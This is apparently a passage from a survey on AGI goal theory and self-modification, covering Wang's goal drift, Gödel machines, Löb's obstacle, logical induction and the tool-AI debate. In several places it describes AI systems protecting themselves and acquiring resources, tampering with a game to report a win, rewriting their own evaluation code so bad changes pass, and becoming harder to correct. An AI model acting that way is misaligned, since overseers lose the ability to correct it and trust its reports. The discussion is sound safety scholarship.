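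The robot might also eventually stop waiting. The priority of waiting fades unless something renews it, and the robot may learn that searching other rooms leads to a charge. Searching and waiting would then conflict, and the robot would do whichever had the higher desire-value.

Wang took the idea that a means can become an end from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who called it "functional autonomy" in 1937. Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for cases where a derived goal no longer serves the goal it came from, or even defeats it. He thinks this will happen in any truly intelligent system and that it does a lot of good, such as when people play music or do science for its own sake. He also considered letting a system derive only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but he thought this would turn it back into a conventional computer with no intelligence.

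But a designer has options besides proving everything and leaving derived goals unchecked. For example, the robot could check once a day whether waiting still leads to charging. This would take some time and sometimes give the wrong answer, but it would catch the most common failures.

### Two negative answers

In April 2012 Wang discussed all this with Muehlhauser in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on AI safety and slow down work on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang disagreed, and on 12 April he summarised his position by answering no to two questions.

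Wang said that people can't make an AGI safe by giving it a carefully designed goal system, because the goals it actively pursues will keep changing with its experience, and its initial goals will only partly restrict them. Even fixed goals would not determine what it does, since a robot with entirely kind goals can still hurt somebody in a situation it doesn't understand. Two days earlier, he had also wondered where the specification of the right goals would come from, since people rarely reach consensus.

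His second question was whether people should work out how to make an AGI safe before working out how to build one, and he again said no. He considers intelligence morally neutral, so the same design can end up with very different goals depending on what its makers put in and on its experience. Controlling an AGI's morality therefore mainly means educating it, especially in its early years. Nobody can write a serious theory of how to educate an AGI without understanding how it works, and Wang expected to learn most of that theory "by interacting with baby AGIs", as many parents learn with their children.

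That December, he gave a fuller argument in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), published in the conference proceedings edited by Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012). An ordinary program has a goal that its programmer chose, and it stops when it reaches that goal. Wang argued that many of an AGI's goals will last its whole life without ever being fully achieved. Its goals will interfere with one another, and the set will keep changing. As the system gains experience, more of its goals will come from its own history and fewer from its designers. He concluded that builders should avoid frameworks that assume a single goal, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible.

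Among writers on AI safety, Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might keep its goals knowably stable through many self-modifications. Wang replied that this requires a system that can accurately foresee the results of its actions, which only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could do. He agreed with Omohundro that an AGI would very probably form goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. But people have such goals too, and most don't pursue them at all costs. He thought the solution was to keep these goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

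Wang therefore had a theory of goals before he had an AGI. It covers how goals arise, compete and fade. He thinks a machine without a mechanism of this kind will not be generally intelligent, which comes close to claiming that building AGI requires a theory of goals. But he thinks a theory of which goals a particular machine will end up with, and how to influence them, must wait.

### Whether original goals drift too

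Muehlhauser replied on 19 April with Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, under which only instrumental goals can adapt, not final ones. He accepted that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligent machine will do, but thought that people who knew its final goals could predict what it would aim for. The more knowledge and resources the machine had, he thought, the more confident they could be. For example, if its only final goal is to play through the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, it will very probably do so.

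The example of the robot by the door is consistent with this reply. The robot's goal of staying charged has not changed, but it has kept an instrumental goal that is no longer useful, which a better reasoner would notice and drop. By itself, Wang's argument from goal derivation shows only that derived goals can drift, not that original ones can.

However, NARS can also lose its original goals. Every goal's priority decays, and when memory runs short the system deletes whatever has the lowest priority. In a footnote to *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022) mention a remedy, which is to keep putting the goal back in. A battery sensor could do this every minute, much as an animal keeps getting hungry. A designer can therefore prevent the loss of original goals, and Wang has not shown that every intelligent system must lose them. Still, a goal that stays in memory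 may not keep controlling the system's behavior, because hundreds of derived goals may be competing with it.

Muehlhauser's argument also has a gap, because it describes an agent that considers a change to its final goal and rejects it, as Gandhi refuses the pill. In NARS, the goal loses priority gradually while the system is busy with other tasks, so the system never considers the change and has no chance to reject it. A more capable NARS might notice that it tends to lose its goals and take precautions, but only while the goal was still strong enough to motivate them.

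Wang answered the point about greater knowledge and resources by saying that even a far more powerful AGI would not be omniscient. This is true, but it shows only that drift can never be ruled out. Imperfectly stable goals could last a week or a million years, and neither man estimated how fast they would drift. The 2020 paper on bounded-rational agents supports only half of Wang's case, because it traced the decay of goals to imperfect optimisation, not incomplete knowledge.

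The two men were also talking about different machines. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as efficiency in using resources to achieve goals, which covers both NARS and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run in full. Wang replied that AIXI is not intelligent by his definition, because it doesn't have to work with insufficient resources, and that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions applied to systems of that type. But a machine that pursued one fixed goal with great skill would be dangerous whether or not Wang called it intelligent. His argument therefore also depends on nobody ever building such a machine, which he told Muehlhauser he believed but didn't prove.

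### What people can work out without an AGI

Muehlhauser also replied that researchers can work on many AI safety problems without knowing how to build an AGI. One is that people don't know what they want, which philosophers and computer scientists can work on now.

This reply holds even if Wang is right about education, because a teacher has to decide what to teach. Wang's complaint that people cannot agree on a specification applies just as much to a curriculum. He could answer that parents bring up decent children without agreeing on any specification. But children are born with dispositions that parents can build on, such as attachment to other people. Wang describes the core of NARS as morally neutral, so its educators would have to supply those dispositions too.

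Xu's work is a small test of how much people can learn on paper about a system's goals. NARS researchers had usually written "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu imagined a system with a button. Pressing it is usually followed by no hurt (frequency 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on is often followed by hurt (0.7). Since pressing usually leads to "not hurt", the system derives a goal to press, although doing nothing would have been just as good. When the light comes on, it may still press, because 0.9 outweighs 0.7, so the goal of avoiding hurt can lead it to do something that often causes hurt.

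Xu proposed a separate form, the "anti-goal", for events a system should avoid, and ran four small tests of 160 cycles each. For the first 80 cycles, the system tried both pressing and not pressing. In the test where pressing under the light caused hurt, the system stopped pressing after those 80 cycles, and its losses almost ceased.

Xu found the fault by reasoning about the logic before running anything, which supports Muehlhauser's view. But Xu could do this only because Wang had already specified how NARS derives goals. The example suggests that theoretical work can be useful once there is a precise design, which is before Wang's baby AGIs exist but later than Muehlhauser wanted the work to start.

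### Education without a guarantee

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang compares a friendly AI to a friendly child, who is usually the product of education, not bioengineering. But he never claimed that education would make an AGI safe. He warns that educators should always be ready for surprises, because they cannot control everything a complicated system experiences. If they could, he thinks, the system would be fully predictable and so not fully intelligent.

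A reader of the dialogue pointed out that if safety research cannot succeed, there is less reason to fund it, but also less reason to fund the research that would create the danger. Wang had told Muehlhauser that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research, but they were arguing about whether the risks were imaginary. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would also want scientists to make bird flu deadlier to learn how to be safe from it. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down. This is a fair point about 2012, though the lack of evidence was also a poor reason for confidence.

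Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) made a better case for building in *Safe Baby AGI*. They argued that the first AGI would start with almost no experience and only the resources people give it, and would be unable to charm its keepers or hide how clever it is. Developers should be able to see whether it is rapidly improving itself or learning harmful skills, and they would have time to intervene because it would not go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. Bieger and his colleagues recommended that developers let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

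If this is right, the lack of a guarantee is no reason to avoid building weak systems, because people can correct their mistakes, but this reasoning doesn't extend to strong ones. Wang's theory makes moving from weak systems to strong ones harder to justify, because he expects an AGI's goals to depend less on its design and more on its history as it gains experience. A baby AGI has the least history, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of the goals it will have later.

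Developers would have one advantage over parents, because they can copy an educated system's memory into other machines and could put many copies into different situations before releasing any of them. They would learn more this way than by watching a single system grow up, but the released system would keep learning in situations that no copy had met. Bieger and colleagues did not explain how developers would know when their comfort was no longer justified, or who would make them stop.

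## Gödel machines and Löb's theorem: proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Wang thinks no realistic system can accurately predict the consequences of changing itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that mathematical statements can refer to themselves. Schmidhuber specified the machine in detail and proved a theorem about how good its rewrites are, but more than twenty years later nobody has built a practical one.

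### How a Gödel machine decides

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of a machine that must find a short round trip through a large network of places before a deadline. The machine gets a single reward at the deadline, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route it has found. A 400 km route gives a reward of 0.0025, and a 320 km route gives about 0.0031.

The machine starts with two programs that share its computer. One is an ordinary, probably mediocre route finder. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for new software for the whole machine and a proof that the new software is better.

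The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it can use without proof. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory. Others cover costs and rewards, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the machine's surroundings. The axioms also include the machine's utility function and its own starting program. The program can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

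The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof by copying an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what the machine finds in part of its memory. Schmidhuber designed these steps so that no incorrect line can get in. The search goes on until a proof ends in what he called a target theorem, which has the form

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(carry on at time *t*).

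Here *u* is the machine's expected utility from then on, accounting for the time spent searching and switching. Suppose the searcher finds a program that shortens routes by removing places where the path crosses itself. If the searcher can prove that switching to this program has higher expected utility than continuing as before, the machine switches at time *t*; otherwise, the old software keeps running. After a switch, the new program may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

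### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem answers the worry that a Gödel machine will make the first improvement it can prove and so miss a much better one. A proof of the target theorem shows that rewriting now is worth more than waiting. This comparison includes both the better rewrites the searcher might find if the machine waited and any further rewrites that this one makes possible.

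"Globally optimal" is a strong term for a rewrite that is only better than waiting for whatever this searcher would find with these axioms in the time it has. Far better programs may exist that it would never find, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this loss is unavoidable, even with a very simple measure of success, whether a program eventually stops and outputs 1. A computer can list all the improvements that are provable in a given system, but no computer can list all the real improvements, so any machine that waits for proofs misses infinitely many of them.

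The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't imply a contradiction. This is not quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that a collapsed bridge is open, the machine may correctly derive that a new route across it is shorter and then be unable to drive it.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

Schmidhuber's first proof searcher tries every possible proof-writing program, giving more time to short ones. If there are *K* possible instructions, a program of *l* instructions gets *K*<sup>−*l*</sup> of the total time. The search then takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program would need on its own.

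The difficulty is the size of the constant. Suppose there are 64 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. Its share of the search time is 64<sup>−20</sup>, or 1 in 2<sup>120</sup>, so the searcher may take about 10<sup>36</sup> steps before it runs the first step of this program. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 42 billion years.

Schmidhuber hoped that the Gödel machine would soon speed up its own search, which earlier designs with fixed searchers could not do. But it has to use its original, slow searcher to find the proof for the first speed-up. He ended the paper by asking which useful theorems builders should add as axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

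Schmidhuber also had to answer readers who pointed out that programs of the time could not prove hard theorems without human help. AI systems can now do so, and a modern prover would be a much better place to start, but it would still need a description of the world to reason from. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8.00 pm and the shops close at 8.30. He thought the agent should easily be able to prove that it must leave now and work out the details of the route later, but the proof is short only if somebody has already supplied axioms about fridges, shops and hunger.

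*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) goes further, arguing that an agent must first make arbitrary assumptions about how probable different surroundings are before it can prove things about its own. On this view, its proofs are no more reliable than an ordinary statistical calculation from the same assumptions. This seems right about shops and hunger, but it is less convincing about the agent's own code. There, a proof can establish that a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one for every possible input, provided the hardware works.

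### Which agents would change their own goals

Some readers asked Schmidhuber whether the machine might swap its utility function for a bogus one that assigns enormous rewards. He replied that it would first have to prove the swap useful according to its current function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for agents that calculate expected utility instead of looking for proofs, provided they change themselves only for a definite gain.

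Everitt and colleagues removed that condition in their 2016 theorem about the "realistic" agent. Like the Gödel machine, this agent judges a rewrite by its current utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is choosing the program that will make its next decision. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so choosing a program that would respond badly to any of them, as judged by the original utility function, lowers the agent's expected utility. The agent therefore chooses a program that responds at least as well as the original would have. That program faces the same choice at the next step, and the same argument applies to it.

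Everitt and colleagues called part of their result nearly tautological, since they had defined good performance by the original utility function. The useful part is the list of conditions, which a designer can compare with a real system. They warned that a reinforcement learning agent that simply maximises its score at each moment can have an incentive to change its utility function.

Their theorem does not rule out other failures. The chess agent that refuses to rewrite its utility function might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win. It might also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because unfamiliar moves usually give worse results in the short run. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a more general version of this danger. If an agent can change what it is able to represent, how it learns, or which edits to itself it accepts,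 it may keep performing well while becoming harder to correct, even if its goal stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove what it would do. The proof is hardest when the new program will also act on proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the effort. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good. If the axioms were faulty, a faster searcher might make harmful rewrites happen sooner. The machine therefore needs some assurance that its own proofs are reliable before it can approve the speed-up.

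Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves successors that closely resemble it and share its goals, and those successors approve similar ones in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Imagine a program that controls the gates of a dam and must never flood the town below. It opens a gate only when it has proved, in a formal theory *T*, that doing so is safe. Engineers offer to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The old program cannot work out every decision its successor will make, because if it could, there would be little point in having the successor. It has to approve the replacement on general grounds, and the natural argument is short:

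1. The successor will open a gate only if *T* proves that opening it is safe.
2. If *T* proves that opening the gate is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So whenever the successor opens a gate, it is safe.

The old program can check the first line by reading its successor's code. It has to prove the second line in *T*, and a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to that proof, even though the program has relied on *T* all along.

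Löb's theorem applies to any theory *T* that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "*T* proves φ", then *T* proves φ. The proof assumes that *T* proves □φ → φ and uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", which Gödel's methods allow us to construct.

- If *T* proves ψ, it can also prove that it proves ψ. Combining these two facts gives φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
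- With the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ.
- *T* can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and from □ψ → φ it gets φ.

Now let φ be "opening gate 3 at noon on Tuesday is safe". *T* can prove the second line of the argument for φ only if it can already prove φ. The old program would therefore have to check each of its successor's decisions in advance, which is the work the successor was meant to take over.

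The designers also cannot choose a theory *T* that proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Such a theory would prove □φ → φ when φ is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. It would therefore be inconsistent, and its proofs would be worthless.

The Löbian obstacle is different from the limit that Moser and colleagues derived for machines that wait for proofs. Under their limit, a machine misses some improvements that are safe but have no proof, and builders might happily give those up. But the Löbian obstacle affects the most obvious kind of successor, one that reasons just as the agent does and has the same goal. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because versions of Löb's theorem also hold for reasoners with limited memory and time.

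The obstacle also arises outside theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. Game theorists and computer scientists use these logics to model agents, but usually not agents that reason about themselves.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

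A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Starting from a theory *T*<sub>0</sub>, we can define *T*<sub>1</sub> as *T*<sub>0</sub> with the added axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, then build *T*<sub>2</sub> from *T*<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and so on. A dam program that uses *T*<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>98</sub>. After a hundred replacements, the program uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each successor may be faster than its predecessor but can prove less, even though the purpose of self-improvement was to produce a more capable program.

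*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. So the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not rule out endless succession. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzle of how an agent can coherently trust reasoning like its own.

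The same 2013 paper on the paradoxes of rational agency proposes letting the successor think but not act. The successor would pass its conclusions to the original agent, which would decide what to do with them. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The dam program could keep replacing its weather forecasting, but could not rewrite the part that decides when to open a gate. That part would never improve, and it may become a bottleneck when everything around it is much faster.

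*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency. Löb's proof needs all of its assumptions, so a logic can block it by dropping one, such as the assumption that if an agent has proved something, it can also prove that it has done so. An agent with such a logic has less insight into its own reasoning, which is an odd limitation for an agent that is supposed to redesign itself.

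Another option is to replace proofs with probabilities. In 2013 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year Paul Christiano and his colleagues described an agent that is almost always right about its own probabilities. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that the probability is in that range. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a partial way around the obstacle.

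A variant of the liar paradox shows why it is only partial. Let *G* be the sentence "the agent gives *G* a probability below 1". If the agent gave *G* a probability below 1, it would be certain that it had, and therefore certain of *G*, which is a contradiction. So it must give *G* a probability of 1. But then it is certain that the probability is below 1, and it is wrong. The mistake is smaller than any positive number, so it is harmless in most calculations, but the agent can never be sure of such exact facts about itself. No program can compute probabilities of this kind for every sentence of arithmetic.

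Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI dealt with that last problem in 2016. Their method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept underpricing some recognisable class of true sentences, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them, so the algorithm has to raise their prices.

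*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of this work, includes a theorem about self-knowledge. If the algorithm's probability for a sentence on day *n* lies clearly between *a* and *b*, the algorithm also assigns the statement that it lies in that range a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows. Liar sentences do not contradict the theorem. For a sentence that is true only if the algorithm gives it a probability below 0.5 that day, the probability settles so close to 0.5 that the algorithm cannot determine whether it is above or below.

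The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it doesn't specify when the algorithm's beliefs about itself will be accurate enough for a particular decision. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. And an agent could know its current beliefs without being able to trust what a more capable successor will do.

### Evidence in place of proof

Some AGI builders, eventually including Schmidhuber, doubted that proof was the right standard at all. Years before the Gödel machine, he and his colleagues had built learners that rewrote parts of themselves and kept only the changes that seemed to work. The success-story algorithm measured the average rate of reward since each change. If a robot had earned two points an hour before a change and three an hour since, the algorithm kept the change. If the average since the change later fell to one and a half, the algorithm undid it.

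Schmidhuber reported that these learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. The older procedure had been run in practice, but in 2003 he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older procedure does not necessarily favour changes that are provably best.

He also co-wrote *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which presents a design for a machine that improves by modelling itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. The machine was meant to start from a small seed program and get better at its job while doing it, in circumstances that its designers had not fully specified.

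Schmidhuber, Bas Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson argued against relying on proof in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They wrote that researchers studying self-improvement usually start with an agent and a proposed change, then ask whether the agent can prove the change beneficial and safe. They thought it much more important to ask where proposed changes come from and how to build an AI that can evaluate them. They proposed "experience-based AI", in which a system's growth depends on what it has learned from experience. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, had recommended $196,650 for Steunebrink's project on the idea.

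They were right that the theory doesn't explain where good ideas come from. The Gödel machine finds candidates by trying programs more or less blindly, and engineers gave the dam program its successor. The theorems in this literature don't show how to design a better learning algorithm.

Relying on evidence also has a weakness, because small risks accumulate when a system rewrites itself many times. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance of one in a thousand of ruining the system's goals. The chance of getting through a thousand rewrites unharmed is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A risk this small is hard to detect by testing, since developers would need about three thousand trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it was below one in a thousand. Risk does not accumulate in this way if each rewrite is proved safe from true axioms.

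How much this matters depends on whether the system or its developers can undo a bad change. The success-story algorithm could undo its changes, and a system that recovers from most of its mistakes can tolerate many of them. But undoing a bad change requires a reliable way to detect it, and a system that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite the code that evaluates its changes. A change that makes this code score the system's work too generously would look like a success.

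### Trust between an agent and its successors

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to Armstrong's observation twelve years later, noting that he had not used it to show that any agent does tile. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it would not want to modify the other given the chance. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI that leaves people free to change it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) had already grouped these problems together. It added that the danger is not limited to malicious successors, because the agent handing over power may not fully understand its own goals.

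Whether an agent trusts its later self depends partly on how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10, and under most standard theories of rational choice you should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays, so its way of deciding does not tile.

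An agent that uses updateless decision theory avoids this by following the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its behaviour and not on how its code is written. This is because, for any plan that involves self-modification, there is an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification.

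They did not find this satisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once has no later self to trust. A more realistic version decides each action as it comes up, but it can then fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose you offer the agent a green or a red button, erase its memory of the choice, and offer the buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it suspects it pressed red before, it will press red again, even though it would have liked to commit to green.

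Their theorem for this version assumes that such traps do not occur. They called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it includes most of the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain, and then looked for weaker ones. They presented all these results as mathematical sketches.

Many current AI systems propose changes to their own code or instructions, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second model, accepts or rejects each one. Moser and colleagues studied the gate rather than the agent, and asked whether a gate that always returns a verdict could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

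No fixed program can act as a gate that accepts every replacement that improves on the present program and rejects all others. Suppose success means outputting 1, and the present program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that is no better or rejects one that is. Adding randomness to the gate or keeping its code secret does not restore the guarantee, though secrecy makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate. The result does not apply to a gate that consults a person, who is not a fixed program, although people also make mistakes.

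This trick depends on letting programs run without a time limit. If the gate tests a limited number of candidates, each with a time limit, it can accept exactly those that score better on the test. A candidate programmed to run the whole gate inside itself would run out of time.

But the test score may still be misleading. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all slightly too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0 on the test although its true score is 10. An update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. The test score rises to 1, the gate accepts the update, and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The agent has lost half its abilities even though its test score rose with each update, nobody tried to cheat, and its goal never changed. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which would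 expose the loss.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also replaces exact guarantees with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that a system still needs an accurate internal model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself. Without one, a system can test a change but cannot predict much about its effects. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that when a system revises the part that chooses its successors, developers must recheck any guarantee that depended on that part. It is still an open question how far the theorems about idealised agents apply to language models that revise themselves many times.

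### Which claims the theorems affect

The theorems give little support to the claim that building AGI requires a theory of goals and self-modification. The Gödel machine has a precise theory of when to rewrite itself, but that theory has not enabled anyone to build an AGI. Löb's theorem does not prevent self-improvement, because a system can test a change, or simply make it, without proving anything. A defender of the claim could say that AGI needs some other theory of goals, perhaps one like Wang's, but would need arguments that don't rely on these theorems.

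The theorems matter more to the safety claim. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found, without an AGI to study, that handing a task to a trusted copy raises a difficulty. Watching early systems would not have made this obvious, which counts against the view that researchers can learn nothing useful about self-modification in advance. But the same work shows that a proof of safety is far away, and if builders must wait for one that covers a realistic machine, they may wait indefinitely. Someone who thinks unproved rewrites are very dangerous will take this as a reason not to let powerful systems rewrite themselves, while Goertzel would take it as a reason to lower the standard. The theorems cannot settle this disagreement because they contain no estimate of how often unproved rewrites go badly wrong.

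On the adjustment claim, Demski and colleagues acknowledge that theorems like theirs are still far from giving much practical advice. But developers can already use some of the simpler results. They can check whether an agent scores its plans by its present goal or by whatever goal it will have later, and they can rerun an old test with a longer time limit.

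## The exchanges of 2011 to 2013 over tool AI and safety from the ground up

Goertzel and Wang had AGI designs of their own when they criticised the theory-first programme, whereas Holden Karnofsky considered it as a possible funder. He co-led GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute. In May 2011 he discussed it by phone with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. They published the call and the following six weeks of emails as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

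Tallinn thought there was at least a one in ten chance that an AGI disaster would kill us, so he wanted people to start on safety tools at once. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. Dario Amodei, a scientist who was also on the call, doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were useful categories.

### An AGI that works like Google Maps

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another, or ignore it. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that did the same for any question, and wrote it out for Tallinn as a few lines of pseudocode, an outline of a program that people can read but a computer cannot run. It has four steps:

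1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good outcome.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and remember the best action so far.
4. Report that action to the user, with predictions of what would follow from it.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished a "tool", which works out the best action and only reports it, from an "agent", which carries it out. If three routes to the airport take 35, 40 and 50 minutes, a tool displays the 35-minute one. If the user asks how to cure a disease, it displays a research plan. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing about an outcome. He also thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so a tool should be the default picture of an AGI.

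Karnofsky expected only the prediction step to need abilities that people and computers did not already have. He thought researchers would discover how human brains turn data into predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. Tallinn answered that this was the step that worried him. Because the program was supposed to be an AGI, he said, its prediction function had to contain almost everything difficult about AGI, and he called it "a rug" that hid all the problems. He asked what would stop such a program from causing harm while it worked on a really hard question. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only a calculation, and that people imagine the results of actions all the time without performing them.

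Tallinn's better objection was that anybody could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short "master" program, which asks the tool for the best action, carries it out, and asks again. In his example, the master program keeps asking which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such a loop was probably easy to write, but he didn't think sensible people would want to run one before they were very confident that it was safe. He wrote that no reasonable person was tempted to let Google Maps drive the car. He worried more about a greedy owner who used the tool to design superweapons, and pointed out that such a person would have no interest in Friendliness theory.

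### Whether tools would make the theory moot

Karnofsky published his critique of the institute in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend it. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools.

Karnofsky claimed that a tool AGI could help so much with designing a safe agent that it would make all earlier work on Friendliness theory "moot". Researchers could ask it what an agent with a given utility function would do, read the predictions, and change the function before running any agent. He had told Tallinn that narrower software might be enough, such as an AI that did only philosophy, but at a superhuman level. Karnofsky wanted to use early systems to develop the theory, whereas Goertzel wanted to study them to learn how their goals behave.

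Karnofsky did not think agents were safe. He accepted much of the danger in the safety claim but rejected the remedy. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI with a "Friendly" utility function and had an apparently airtight argument for it, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, the values behind it might be wrong, or the AGI might have a flawed model of the world that showed up only after it had changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail if nobody can try them out and correct them.

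His argument depends on the order of events. Tallinn summarised it as a bet that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. He gave this less than a 10 per cent chance because of the number of conditions alone. That is fairly pessimistic, since three independent conditions that each had a 46 per cent chance would all hold about 10 per cent of the time. Karnofsky replied that the institute's scenario needed at least as many conditions, and that people can restate any prediction as a long list of them. Counting conditions therefore couldn't settle the disagreement. Karnofsky also thought it more likely that narrow AI would overtake the institute's work before any AGI arrived.

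### The reply on planning and explanation

Yudkowsky wrote *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He argued that the pseudocode had four "magical" parts, whose workings nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan, and explaining it.

The pseudocode tries every possible action, which no computer can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Researchers did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software, not by thinking harder about individual moves. To outdo them, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code as part of "finding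 a good plan", which involves much more than scoring a few routes to the airport.

A tool's answers are also difficult to explain. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The user has to trust the answer without checking it or discard it. Karnofsky later called this a good argument.

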